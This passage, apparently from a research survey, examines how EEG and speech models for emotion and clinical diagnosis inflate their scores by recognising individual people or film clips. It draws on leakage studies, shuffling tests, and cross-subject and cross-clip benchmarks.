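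In DAIC-WOZ each person has a single label, so a model that recognises a voice from the training data can repeat that person's label. In RAVDESS every actor recorded the same mix of emotions, so recognising the actor doesn't help predict the emotion. WESAD is similar because every participant went through every condition. In DEAP, recognising the person helps somewhat because people differ in how they use the rating scales.

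The shortcut works only for people in the training data, so cross-subject evaluation takes this part of the score away.

### One label per person

Wang and colleagues (2024, last revised July 2026) measured how much this matters. They trained one type of network on five EEG datasets, splitting the data 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets, either by window or by person. In some tasks each person supplied examples of every label, for instance by imagining movements of the fists or the feet, while in the others the label was a diagnosis.

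| Dataset | What the network predicted | Labels per person | F1, shared people | F1, new people | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMIDB | imagined fists or feet | several | 65.98 | 65.38 | 0.60 |
| AOPD | ordinary or unusual stimulus | several | 65.25 | 64.35 | 0.90 |
| mTBI-ODD | type of stimulus (three) | several | 67.63 | 65.77 | 1.86 |
| AOPD | Parkinson's or healthy | one | 98.35 | 67.69 | 30.66 |
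| PD-RS | Parkinson's or healthy | one | 98.55 | 60.15 | 38.40 |
| ADFTD | two dementias or healthy | one | 97.66 | 47.89 | 49.77 |

AOPD gives the cleanest comparison because the same 50 people's recordings have both kinds of label. Wang and colleagues argue that inter-subject variability is the same in both tasks because the people are the same, so something else must explain the larger drop. That doesn't quite follow, since people could respond similarly to an unusual stimulus and still differ greatly in whatever distinguishes Parkinson's patients.

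In their next, more convincing experiment, they shuffled the diagnoses between people but kept one label per person, so a healthy participant's windows might all be labelled "Parkinson's". The network could then predict the label only by recognising the person. On people who were also in the training data, it still scored 98.15%, almost the same as with the real diagnoses. On new people it scored 49.60%, which is chance. The near-perfect score with real diagnoses is therefore no evidence that the network had detected Parkinson's. In the stimulus task, where the researchers shuffled the labels of individual windows, the score fell to chance even on people who were in the training data.

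None of the five datasets is an emotion dataset. ACRNN lost 34 points on DEAP valence when it was tested on new people instead of randomly split windows. Wang and colleagues group emotion recognition with the tasks that have several labels per person, which would suggest a drop of only a point or two. The drop was probably larger because emotion trials are longer. In the stimulus and movement tasks, each example is the response to one event lasting a few seconds at most. An emotion trial supplies dozens of windows with the same label, as a patient does in a diagnosis dataset, so recognising the trial can help a model even when recognising the person does not.

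Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues had already used the shuffling test on smartphone recordings in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019), where they called the problem identity confounding. One of their datasets had at least 100 voice recordings from each of 22 men, half of whom had Parkinson's. The researchers split the recordings at random between training and test sets, shuffled the diagnoses between the men 1,000 times, and trained a classifier each time. The shuffled labels gave an average AUROC of 0.95. The score with the real labels fell in the middle of the shuffled scores, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about the disease.

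The same test gave a better result on a finger-tapping task, where the score with real labels was higher than almost all the shuffled scores. The classifier had therefore learned something about Parkinson's as well as about the people. In both tasks the shuffled scores fell as the number of participants grew, because hundreds of people are harder to tell apart than 22. Chaibub Neto and colleagues note that their test doesn't carry over directly to datasets where each person has several labels.

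### Clinical EEG

Studies that diagnose disorders from EEG are especially prone to this shortcut, because they usually have one label per person and thousands of windows. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 63 papers that used deep learning for such diagnoses. Only 17 clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split. Of the nine papers on depression, four split the windows without regard to the person, three held people out, and two were unclear.

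They also trained a published network to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's disease from 49 people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Two papers made similar comparisons for other disorders. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, used three public datasets, and Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, studied attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children and Parkinson's in adults. Aggul's figures are balanced accuracy, and the others are plain accuracy.

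| Study | Diagnosis | People | Windows split at random | New people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookshire and colleagues | Alzheimer's | 98 | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Racz and Csukly | schizophrenia | 84 | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Racz and Csukly | schizophrenia | 77 | 88.8% | 59.4% |
| Racz and Csukly | schizophrenia | 28 | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| Aggul | ADHD | 121 | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Aggul | Parkinson's | 149 | 92.0% | 56.2% |

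The schizophrenia figures come from REVE, a foundation model, meaning a large network pretrained on a vast collection of unlabelled EEG. Its accuracy fell by an average of 22.5 points, even though pretraining on thousands of people might be expected to make a model less sensitive to whose EEG it is given. Racz and Csukly found a plausible reason when they plotted features from the three datasets. Windows from one person formed tight clusters that barely overlapped with anyone else's, while patients and healthy people were mixed together.

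These drops reflect both identity recognition and leakage between neighbouring windows in the training and test sets. Aggul's windows overlapped by half. When each person has only one diagnosis, a model can get the right answer by recognising the patient or by matching a window to its neighbour, and accuracy can't distinguish the two.

Brookshire and colleagues also tested a network on epileptic seizures, which come and go within one patient. Its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1% on new patients, a much smaller drop than for Alzheimer's. They explain that the network couldn't simply learn one label for each patient, but it could still benefit from seeing other segments of the same seizure or learning what seizures look like in that patient.

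Extra windows also do little to make a score more precise. Aggul had 15,014 two-second windows from the 121 children, but when each child's windows were combined into one prediction, the 95% interval for the best network's balanced accuracy ran from 66% to 80%.

### Depression in the voice

The best-controlled test on an affective dataset comes from *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which used DAIC-WOZ. Yeh and colleagues kept the test set and the amount of training data fixed, whereas comparing two splits usually changes both along with the speakers. They cut the interviews into segments of five utterances and set aside 38 of the 189 people. The test set for every experiment was half of the segments from each of these people, 714 in total.

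They then built two training sets of 5,117 segments each. One came entirely from the other 151 people. For the second, they replaced 714 of those segments with the remaining segments from the 38 test speakers, so the two sets differed in only about one segment in seven. The table shows accuracy for models in which they also fine-tuned the pretrained speech networks.

| Model | No test speakers in training | Test speakers in training | Gap |
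|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | 58.74% | 97.65% | 38.91 |
| the same, adversarial | 62.36% | 94.78% | 32.42 |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | 70.31% | 98.31% | 28.00 |
| the same, adversarial | 66.57% | 96.49% | 29.92 |
| XLS-R plus standard voice measures | 58.68% | 66.99% | 8.31 |
| the same, adversarial | 54.76% | 54.76% | 0.00 |

Swapping one-seventh of the training data raised the first model's accuracy by 39 points. The adversarial versions add a penalty whenever a second classifier can identify the speaker from the model's features. The penalty narrowed the gap by about six points for one wav2vec model and widened it by two for the other. When the training data included the test speakers, the two adversarial wav2vec models still identified the speaker 67% and 89% of the time, compared with 2.6% by chance. The experiment therefore can't show how accurate the models would be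 if their features contained no information about the speaker.

The last row looks like a success, because the gap has disappeared, but the model seems to have stopped using the recordings. If a model always gives the same answer and is right for a share $p$ of the test segments, its precision for that answer is $p$ and its recall is 1, so

$$F1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

For $p = 0.5476$ this is 0.7077, exactly the F1 score that Yeh and colleagues list for both training sets. So 54.76%, or 391 of the 714 segments, appears to be the baseline score on this test for a model that ignores the audio. The first model scored 58.74% on new speakers, only about four points above that baseline, and even the best model beats it by less than 16 points.

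By the same arithmetic, either 45% or 55% of the test segments come from depressed speakers, although only 30% of the participants are depressed. Another sample of 38 people would give a different baseline and probably different scores.

Yeh and colleagues present the overlapping training set as a model of repeat diagnosis, where a clinic has earlier recordings of a patient. But each DAIC-WOZ participant gave only one interview, so the training and test segments share a microphone, a room and that day's mood as well as a voice. A real follow-up happens on another day, and often because the patient's condition may have changed. A model that links a particular voice with "depressed" could keep giving that label after the patient has recovered.

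### What holding people out leaves in place

Some datasets that appear to measure a passing state have labels that rarely change within a person, as with a diagnosis, so a model can score well by recognising the person. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, examined a stress dataset with 70 recordings from 17 people. The labels came from a questionnaire about the previous week, and 14 of the 17 people had the same label in all their recordings. Another team had earlier reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90 with the same people in the training and test data, but that was the best of four random splits, and the worst gave 0.67. When Lin and colleagues tested three foundation models on people left out of training, the models scored between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than guessing.

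They also warn that a good score on new people can be misleading. Groups with different labels may differ in other lasting ways, and a model can pick up on those differences in people it has never seen. In the Alzheimer's comparison by Brookshire and colleagues, for example, the patients were on average ten years older than the comparison group. A network that detected only age could have beaten chance on new people from the same clinic. (Theirs didn't manage even that.)

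According to Lin and colleagues, the way to separate a state from a lasting trait is to record the same person under both labels. Researchers can do this for stress or sleep loss but not for dementia. When each person has only one label, the difference between diagnostic groups is part of the difference between people, so researchers can't remove all identity information from a model's features without also removing the difference between the groups. This is a further problem for adversarial training on DAIC-WOZ.

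Removing identity can help when each person's data includes both labels. Lin and colleagues took features from the three foundation models for 36 people who rested and then did mental arithmetic. They deleted the directions in the features that separated one person's average from another's, and balanced accuracy at telling arithmetic from rest in new people rose by 6 to 12 points. Everyone did both tasks, so identity couldn't have served as a shortcut, and the differences between people must have been making the tasks harder to tell apart. This agrees with the benefit of subtracting each person's resting level. The gains were mostly small and less consistent for sleep deprivation, which has no established EEG marker.

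People can be recognised in EEG partly by the background shape of the signal. The signal weakens steadily as frequency rises, more steeply in some people than in others. Removing this background made people 9 to 19 points harder to identify in two of the three models but made almost no difference in REVE. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the features that identify people last from one day to the next. Lin and colleagues cite work that found the background shape stable within a person across sessions, so at least some of these features probably last.

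### People who rate almost everything high

When labels come from self-ratings, knowing who a person is helps predict the label, but less than it does when the label is a diagnosis. Mowla, Cano and colleagues (2020), in *Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces*, showed pictures to students who rated each one from 1 to 5, and counted ratings of 3 or more as high. One participant never rated arousal below 3, so all of that person's arousal labels were "high". The researchers moved the cut-off to 4 for that participant alone, which produced two classes but meant that a rating of 3 counted as "low" for one person and "high" for everyone else.

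Few DEAP participants give nearly all videos the same label, so recognising the person adds only a few points of accuracy. Mowla and colleagues calculated that the average participant's more common class covers 59% of videos for valence, 64% for arousal and 66% for dominance. A model that only recognised participants, even perfectly, would score in that range. Participants' rating habits therefore can't explain the DEAP accuracies above 90%, but recognising individual trials can.

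Identity matters much more when people rate their mood in daily life. In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) used two datasets in which people reported their stress or happiness while their phones logged their location. They trained models on each person's own data to predict whether a day was stressful or happy, and compared them with a personal baseline that always predicts that person's usual state.

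| Dataset and label | Errors, each person's usual state | Errors, best model |
|---|---|---|
| StudentLife, stress | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| Friends and Family, stress | 25.2% | 23.4% |
| Friends and Family, happiness | 16.5% | 18.7% |

None of the models was significantly better than the personal baseline, which guesses each person's average, and the happiness model was worse. They all looked good next to a rule that gives everyone the same answer, because people's moods varied far less from day to day than they differed from each other. For some mood measures, the personal baseline explains over 80% of the variance. DeMasi and colleagues found that about 77% of the studies they reviewed left it out. They propose reporting "user lift", which is how many fewer errors a model makes for each person than the personal baseline does.

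### What "speaker memorisation" can mean in acted speech

Baah-Mensah and Owusu blame the drop in their speech audit on models that memorise an actor's voice instead of learning the emotion. They argue that this is possible because the same actors record every emotion, but that design prevents it, since knowing the actor doesn't reveal the emotion. On RAVDESS, a perfect speaker recogniser would score only 13% on emotion. EMO-DB's 535 clips can't be spread evenly over ten speakers and seven emotions, so speaker identity may help a little there, but not nearly enough to explain the 92% that several models reached.

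Person-specific cues could produce such scores. A model may learn, for example, that one actor goes quiet instead of shouting when angry, and then apply that rule to the actor's other clips. This is real emotion recognition, but it doesn't transfer to strangers. Such scores could also come from near-duplicates, like the altered copies of test clips in some of the audit's training data. RAVDESS itself has milder duplicates, because each actor records eight clips per emotion using only two sentences, and so says each sentence four times with the same intended emotion.

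The audit can't measure the two effects separately, because the configurations with and without altered copies also used different models. A better experiment would use one model and borrow the design of Yeh and colleagues. With RAVDESS, researchers could choose 12 of the 24 actors and test on the 360 clips in which they say one of the two sentences. Each training set would have 720 clips, of which 360 would always come from the other 12 actors. The remaining 360 would vary:

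- more clips from the other 12 actors
- the test actors saying the other sentence
- altered copies of the test clips themselves

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers would alter every clip in the varying half the same way. The gain from the first option to the second would measure the effect of person-specific cues, and the further gain from the altered copies would measure the effect of duplication.

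The researchers could check the result with a shuffling test, renaming the emotions separately for each actor so that one actor's angry clips all become "sad" and another's become "happy", and using the new names in both training and testing. A model that had learned only what each emotion sounds like in general would perform at chance, while one that relies on person-specific cues could still do well on familiar actors. Of the audit's datasets, RAVDESS suits this test best because it has the most actors who each recorded every emotion several times.

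## Models that recognise the film clip instead of the emotion

Holding out people stops a model from benefiting by recognising them, but in SEED and FACED the held-out people watched the same film clips as everyone else, and the experimenters gave each clip one emotion label. A model that can tell from a new person's EEG which clip is playing can therefore predict the label without detecting any emotion. In their survey, Li and colleagues say that emotion recognition has no identity shortcut, because knowing who someone is doesn't reveal what they feel. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, reply that the clip can still reveal the label.

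### How a clip reveals its label

Let $z$ be the clip and $y$ the label. The designers of SEED and FACED fixed a rule $\pi$ that gives every clip its label:

$$y = \pi(z).$$

SEED has five clips for each of its three emotions. FACED has three clips for each of eight emotions, plus four neutral clips. LOSO evaluation changes the person but not the mapping $\pi$ from clips to emotion labels, so a perfect clip recogniser would score 100% on both datasets.

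A clip can affect the EEG whatever the viewer feels, because the brain responds to changes in picture and sound. *Temporal Contrastive Alignment of EEG and Naturalistic Video* (Yao, Geirnaert and Bertrand, 2026) describes earlier work in which EEG tracked the contrast and movement in a film mainly because sudden cuts set off strong visual responses. A fast-cut comedy and a slow funeral scene could therefore produce different EEG even in a bored viewer.

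Recognising the clip helps a model less when viewers rate their own feelings, since two people may rate the same clip differently. This may be one reason the networks in the EEGain benchmark clearly beat a constant prediction on SEED but rarely did on self-rated datasets.

### Training on pairs of people who watched the same clip

A popular way to make EEG models work on new people may strengthen the clip cue. In contrastive training, a network learns to give similar features to matching pairs of examples and dissimilar features to other pairs. *Contrastive Learning of Subject-Invariant EEG Representations for Cross-Subject Emotion Recognition* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version called CLISA, which pairs two people's EEG from the same clip. It builds on studies showing that people's brain activity is correlated when they watch the same thing. Making the features of the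 two recordings similar should remove what is peculiar to each person, and a classifier then learns the emotions from what remains.

Let $u_i$ be the features of one person's EEG during clip $i$, and $v_j$ those of another person's during clip $j$. In simplified form, the network minimises

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, v_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity and $\tau$ sets how heavily the closest matches count. The loss is small when the second person's EEG from clip $i$ resembles the first person's more than EEG from any other clip does.

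A network that detects only emotion can't minimise the contrastive loss. Suppose it detects emotion perfectly and compares all 15 SEED clips at once. Its features for the five sad clips are identical, so the matching clip ties with four others and the loss can't fall below $\log 5$, or about 1.6. A network that also distinguishes clips with the same emotion can push the loss towards zero. Training therefore rewards any feature that viewers of one clip share and viewers of other clips lack, including responses to cuts and sounds.

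Later methods keep the pairing. MSHCL, which Chang, Zhang and colleagues present in *Multi-Scale Hyperbolic Contrastive Learning for Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition*, adds a second loss at the level of emotions. *Cross-subject EEG signals-based emotion recognition using contrastive learning* also combines the two losses, with 97.70% accuracy on SEED. Another successor, according to *Beyond Modeling Order* (2026), allows for people responding to a clip at slightly different times. The paper that introduced it, *Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Based on Temporal Asynchronous Alignment Contrastive Learning* (2026), describes CLISA as aligning people in "the same emotional states", which assumes that people who watch the same clip feel the same emotion.

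### Three tests for clip recognition

Xu and Plataniotis tested CLISA, MSHCL and DAEST, which uses the same pairing as the other two but a different network. They used each team's released code and cut the EEG into one-second windows. They ran the methods on SEED and on two versions of FACED, one with all nine emotions and one with only positive and negative clips.

For the first test, they froze the encoder, the part of the network that turns EEG into features, and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to name the clip from those features. They then tested the probe on new people. An encoder that detected only the emotion would narrow a SEED clip down to five candidates, so the probe would name it correctly 20% of the time. The probe therefore has to beat 20%, not just the 6.7% expected from blind guessing.

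For the second test, they borrowed a relabelling method from *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025). That paper used EEG from ten people who each saw 72 pictures 72 times, and sorted the pictures into 12 meaningless groups, each with one picture from every real category. One network had learned the individual pictures, so it picked the right group 19.5% of the time for pictures it had trained on but 8.5% of the time for new ones, where guessing gives 8.3%.

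Xu and Plataniotis did the same with clips and extended the test to new people. They sorted the SEED clips into five invented groups, each with one positive, one neutral and one negative clip, so knowing a clip's emotion doesn't help predict its group. They trained a classifier to predict the group, then tested it on new people with both clips from the training data and held-out clips. Any higher accuracy on the familiar clips must come from features specific to those clips.

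The third test measures how much worse the classifier recognises emotion when the clips are new as well as the people. It holds out a block of people and a block of clips together, and retrains the classifier on everything else. Removing clips also leaves less training data, so comparing the result with an ordinary LOSO score would be unfair. The test instead compares it with the score of the same classifier, trained on the same reduced data and tested on the same new people watching clips that were in the training data.

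| Task | Method | Accuracy on new people | Probe names the clip | Gap on invented groups (points) | Emotion accuracy lost on new clips (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACED, 2 classes | CLISA | 69.7% | 38.1% | 19.0 | 17.9 |
| | MSHCL | 75.6% | 27.0% | 23.9 | 5.4 |
| | DAEST | 79.6% | 58.5% | 24.5 | 26.1 |
| FACED, 9 classes | CLISA | 43.5% | 36.4% | 6.0 | 26.0 |
| | MSHCL | 47.2% | 25.5% | 21.6 | 2.2 |
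| | DAEST | 63.6% | 55.3% | 13.3 | 44.4 |
| SEED, 3 classes | CLISA | 85.5% | 40.3% | 38.8 | 12.1 |
| | DAEST | 84.6% | 43.9% | 46.6 | 12.2 |

(MSHCL is missing from SEED because the rerun reached only 48% there, against a published 89%.)

The probe identifies the clip six to fifteen times as often as guessing would. Its accuracy also exceeds what emotion alone would allow, except on nine-class FACED, where that limit is 33.3% and MSHCL falls below it. On SEED, the gaps on invented groups are so large that, for people they had not trained on, the classifiers must have put familiar clips in the right group about 60% of the time or more.

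The clip recognition measured by the probe doesn't fully explain the SEED scores. If a model identified the correct clip 40.3% of the time and its errors were spread evenly over the other 14 clips, its emotion accuracy would be 57%, because four of those 14 have the right emotion. CLISA reached 85.5%. Either the classifier can use more clip information than a linear probe finds, or the features also contain information that clips of the same emotion share.

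### Correcting the loss

The table gives balanced accuracy on two-class FACED, where guessing gives 50%. The losses in the last column are corrected because the best training epoch for every method in the study was chosen on the test data, which raises scores more on the small test sets of the joint hold-out. Xu and Plataniotis measured this effect by shuffling the training labels, so that there was nothing real to learn, and rerunning everything.

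| Training labels and test clips | CLISA | MSHCL | DAEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels, familiar clips | 71.72 | 76.42 | 81.76 |
| Real labels, new clips | 60.21 | 74.02 | 61.01 |
| Drop with real labels | 11.51 | 2.40 | 20.75 |
| Shuffled labels, familiar clips | 55.33 | 55.43 | 54.73 |
| Shuffled labels, new clips | 61.71 | 58.37 | 60.10 |
| Drop with shuffled labels | −6.39 | −2.94 | −5.37 |
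| Corrected loss | 17.90 | 5.35 | 26.12 |

With real labels, CLISA scores 71.72% on familiar clips and 60.21% on new ones, a drop of 11.51 points. With shuffled labels, it scores 55.33% and 61.71%, so the procedure alone makes new clips look 6.39 points easier. Subtracting this false gain gives

$$11.51 - (-6.39) = 17.90.$$

The correction assumes that picking the best epoch inflates scores equally with real and shuffled labels, which nobody has checked. This correction accounts for about a third of CLISA's drop in score and more than half of MSHCL's.

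When both the person and the clip are new, CLISA scores 60.21% with real labels and 61.71% with shuffled ones, and DAEST scores 61.01% and 60.10%. On this evidence, neither model can distinguish positive from negative feelings in this setting, but MSHCL can, as it scores 74.02% with real labels and 58.37% with shuffled ones.

Xu and Plataniotis call the drop in accuracy a lower bound on how much accuracy comes from memorising clips. They held out clips only when retraining the final classifier, and the frozen encoder had already trained on all of them. An encoder that had not trained on the test clips would probably do worse. MSHCL's results may be especially inflated because its emotion-level loss uses information about which clips share an emotion, so the encoder may already have learned the labels of the held-out clips.

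DAEST's 44-point loss is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Each joint test set on nine-class FACED covers only three emotions, the same three that lost clips from the training data. That imbalance could bias a classifier against the correct answers even if it had not memorised any clips.

Xu and Plataniotis also say that they did not test whether the pairing causes the problem. All three methods use it, so there is no encoder without it for comparison. The experiment by Yao and colleagues offers indirect evidence that contrastive training can exploit familiar videos. They trained a model to match EEG to features of the video being watched, using 19 people and 13 silent videos filmed without cuts. It beat a simpler linear method on new people watching familiar videos but did worse than that method on new videos. It reached similar accuracy on familiar videos even after they shifted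 the video features in time, out of alignment with the EEG. But this model paired EEG with video instead of pairing people, and the study was not about emotion.

### Earlier tests with new people and new clips

Models can depend on clips even without contrastive training. Hu and colleagues raised the problem in 2021 and proposed a remedy that needs no new recordings. They train a model on other people's responses to some clips, then test it on the new person's responses to different clips. Using support vector machines on four datasets, they compared this with the usual test, which uses the same clips for training and testing.

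On SEED-IV and SEED-V, which use new clips in each session, accuracy was generally higher when the training and test clips were the same. On SEED, which repeats its clips in every session, the choice of training and test sessions made little difference. The lower accuracy across sessions on SEED-IV and SEED-V therefore probably comes from the new clips and not from recording on another day.

They divided DEAP's 40 videos into two halves and found a fairly large clip effect for arousal and almost none for valence. They suggest that a video excites most viewers to a similar degree, but whether viewers find it pleasant depends more on the person. Alternatively, valence accuracy may have been too low to fall further, since Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues found it at chance for new people even with familiar videos.

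Bendrich, Kumar and Scheme (2022), in *Feature Selection for Continuous within- and Cross-User EEG-Based Emotion Recognition*, held out people and films together on AMIGOS, and Xu and Plataniotis adopted this joint hold-out from them. Bendrich and colleagues used EEG recorded while people watched four long film excerpts. Three outside raters judged valence and arousal from each viewer's face every 20 seconds, so the label could change during a film. The table gives F1 scores for the best selection of features and for a linear classifier using all 217 features.

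| Held out | Valence, best selection | Valence, all features | Arousal, best selection | Arousal, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.706 | 0.648 | 0.699 | 0.664 |
| Film | 0.648 | 0.604 | 0.684 | 0.647 |
| Person and film | 0.594 | 0.521 | 0.686 | 0.605 |

Valence scores fall by 0.11 to 0.13 when the film is new as well as the person. Arousal scores hardly change with the best feature selection but fall by 0.06 with all features. The comparison using all features is more reliable, because Bendrich and colleagues kept whichever selection scored highest in each test. Neither comparison has a matched baseline, so some of the drop may come from training on three films instead of four.

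AMIGOS also shows that a film can reveal the label even when nobody has fixed it in advance. Raters gave low valence to 97% of the samples from *The Dark Knight* and low arousal to 98%, so a model that recognised the film could answer "low" for both and nearly always be right. Xu and Plataniotis recommend also testing on DEAP and AMIGOS because the clip doesn't fix the label there. That should weaken the shortcut but won't remove it.

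### Memorised clips or too few clips

Researchers choose clips that evoke real feelings in most viewers, so memorisation may not explain all of the drop in accuracy on new clips. For a five-emotion experiment in *Investigating EEG-Based Functional Connectivity Patterns for Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2020), 20 volunteers scored a pool of clips from 0 to 5 for how well they evoked the intended emotion. The researchers kept nine clips per emotion, all with an average score of at least 3. If most viewers of a sad clip feel sad, some of the similarity in their EEG may reflect sadness.

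A model could then learn a real but narrow version of an emotion. After training on five sad clips, it might recognise grief but not loneliness, and so fail on a clip about a lonely person. In the joint hold-out, that failure would look like memorisation. The matched baseline doesn't prevent this, since it tests the model on the same clips used in training. The loss is therefore a lower bound on how much accuracy depends on familiar clips, but not necessarily on how much comes from recognising clips instead of emotions.

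The relabelling test shows that the features contain clip-specific information that works across people, but it also leaves open whether emotion classifiers use that information. A classifier trained on invented groups has nothing else to use, whereas one trained on emotions might rely on emotion.

Some findings support the more charitable reading. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2025) reports that a network trained only to tell SEED's clips apart gave similar features to clips with the same emotion. Emotion could explain this, but so could a shared style, if the sad clips are mostly slow and quiet. Yao and colleagues found that a link between EEG and video carried over to new material when they averaged the EEG of a whole group, which suggests that noise and individual differences hide the link in one person's recording.

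*Masked Generative-Contrastive Representation Learning for Cross-Dataset EEG-Based Emotion Recognition* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that some emotion recognition survives on new clips. Its method also treats EEG recordings from the same clip as matching, but weights each match by how similar the recordings are. The model was first trained on FACED without labels and then adapted to three datasets from the SEED family, so the first stage never involved the test clips. Two of the three, SEED-IV and SEED-V, also allow a test on new clips. On new people, accuracy on SEED-IV was 41.5% with clips from the same session and 40.1% with new clips from another session. On SEED-V it was 35.0% and 33.6%.

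Guessing gives 25% on SEED-IV and 20% on SEED-V, so the model kept about nine-tenths of its advantage over guessing when the clips changed. Weng and colleagues conclude that it learned stable emotional states instead of particular videos. That seems reasonable, but the advantage was already small. Six competing methods started from even lower scores on SEED-IV and also lost little, between 0.4 and 2.3 points. Some information about emotion seems to carry over to new people and new clips, but far less than scores of 85% on SEED suggest.

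Removing the clips altogether gives a similarly modest result. In *Multi-dataset Joint Pre-training of Emotional EEG Enables Generalizable Affective Computing* (2025), researchers pretrained a model on six datasets of people watching videos, then adapted it to people who were imagining emotional scenes. On new people, accuracy was about 21%, compared with 18% for a simple baseline. The low accuracy doesn't show that the model had relied on the clips, because imagined feelings may be weaker or harder to time.

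Existing data could show more directly whether a model recognises the clip or the emotion. According to *Identifying Stable Patterns over Time for Emotion Recognition from EEG* (2016), SEED's participants reported their reactions after every clip, and FACED's participants rated theirs too. Researchers could test models on trials where the viewer's report contradicts the clip's label, such as a sad clip that left someone unmoved. A model that recognises the clip would still predict "sad", while one that detects the feeling should match the viewer's report more often. There may be few such trials, and people's reports are imperfect, but the test would need no new recordings.

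## Using some data from the new person

A device has no data on a new user at first, but it starts recording their signals as soon as they put it on, and it can prompt them to label a few. Methods for adapting a model to a new person differ mainly in how much of this data they need.

| Access | What the method uses from the new person | Typical methods | When a product could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
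| None | nothing | more varied training data, pretrained encoders, features common to all training subjects | from the first minute |
| Unlabelled | signals without labels | per-person normalisation, domain adaptation, retrieval from the person's own history | after some hours or days of wear |
| Labelled | a few signals with labels | fine-tuning, personal models | after a calibration session |

Scores are comparable only between methods with the same access to the new person's data. A method that reaches 80% after an hour of someone's unlabelled recordings isn't better than one that reaches 75% in the first minute, because the scores come from different stages of using the device. Published results often mix levels of access. *NeuroOnline* (2026) tests EEG models on new people in FACED, but on SEED-V it divides each person's trials between training and testing. *EMOD* (2025) trains on the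 first SEED session and tests on the third, so all 15 test subjects have supplied labelled data.

### With no data from the new person

Li and colleagues call this setting domain generalisation. The model has to learn a relationship between signals and labels that holds across all the training subjects, in the hope that it also holds for others. Training on more varied subjects should help, and pretraining is the easiest way to include them because it doesn't need emotion labels. A network might learn to fill in hidden parts of EEG recordings from thousands of people. Researchers then either freeze the network and train a small classifier on its features (linear probing) or adjust all its weights on the emotion data (full fine-tuning).

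In *OmniEEG-Bench*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten pretrained EEG models under fixed rules. They froze each encoder and tested it on new people. For some datasets, they also tested it on new trials from people in the training data. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the best model in each test.

| Dataset | Guessing | New people | New trials, familiar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 33.3% | 54.3% | 57.6% |
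| SEED-IV | 25.0% | 33.4% | 34.1% |
| SEED-V | 20.0% | 29.0% | 26.3% |
| DEAP, valence | 50.0% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| FACED | 11.1% | 48.1% | 48.4% |

These models score at most three points lower on new people, but their scores on familiar people are low to begin with. The exception is CBraMod on FACED, where the other models scored about 20% or less. CBraMod's lead is surprising because it was pretrained on hospital recordings without emotion labels. It may respond more strongly than the other models to the particular film clips, which were the same for training and test subjects.

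The number of people in the pretraining data doesn't explain much of the difference between models. Four of the ten models learned from the same hospital collection of 14,987 people, but on SEED, CBraMod scored 52.5%, Neuro-GPT 46.6%, FEMBA 43.4% and BENDR 33.3%, which is chance. Across all 58 tasks in the benchmark, which include sleep staging and diagnosis, models pretrained on more datasets tended to rank higher, while the number of people and hours of recording mattered less. Newer models also ranked higher, so part of the apparent benefit of more datasets may come from other improvements in design.

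Fine-tuning the whole encoder usually works better than freezing it. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning did significantly better for nine of 12 pretrained models across 13 datasets. CBraMod had the best leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) score on SEED, 53.6%. Scores in two other benchmarks were close to that: DeepConvNet, a much older network without pretraining, reached 55% in Kukhilava and colleagues' benchmark, and the average in Liu and colleagues' *LibEER* was 52.6%. The three benchmarks prepared the data differently, so small differences between their scores mean little, but pretraining has clearly not solved the problem of generalizing to new people on SEED. *EEG-FM-Compass* also found that larger models weren't reliably better and that specialist networks trained from scratch stayed competitive on many tasks.

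Some models were unintentionally pretrained on data from the test subjects. LaBraM's pretraining data included SEED, so its encoder had already trained on recordings of the people held out in a SEED test. *EMOD* leaves LaBraM out of its SEED comparison for this reason. The pretraining used these recordings without labels, which puts LaBraM in the unlabelled row of the table. *EEG-FM-Compass* recalculated every ranking without the datasets each model had pretrained on, and the top models stayed in the same order.

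In speech, pretrained encoders do much better on new people. In Baah-Mensah and Owusu's audit, frozen wav2vec 2.0 reached 70.8% on new speakers in RAVDESS, where guessing gives about 13%. They suggested that pretraining had removed individual vocal traits from its features, but evidence from HuBERT, a similar encoder, counts against this. *Speaker Normalization for Self-supervised Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022) reports that HuBERT recognized emotion better in unknown speakers after training that made speakers harder to identify from its features. Those features must therefore have contained speaker information before the training. The method also improved results for familiar speakers, so it probably did more than help the model handle new ones.

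Like that study, a family of methods aims for features that carry little information about who is speaking. Some train the encoder against a second network that tries to identify the training subject. Contrastive methods train the encoder to produce similar features for different people watching the same clip, though this may strengthen clip recognition instead. All of these methods need only the training subjects' identities, but they can't remove a difference that no training subject shows. When each person has a single label, as in depression datasets, removing identity also tends to remove information about the label.

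### With unlabelled recordings: normalisation

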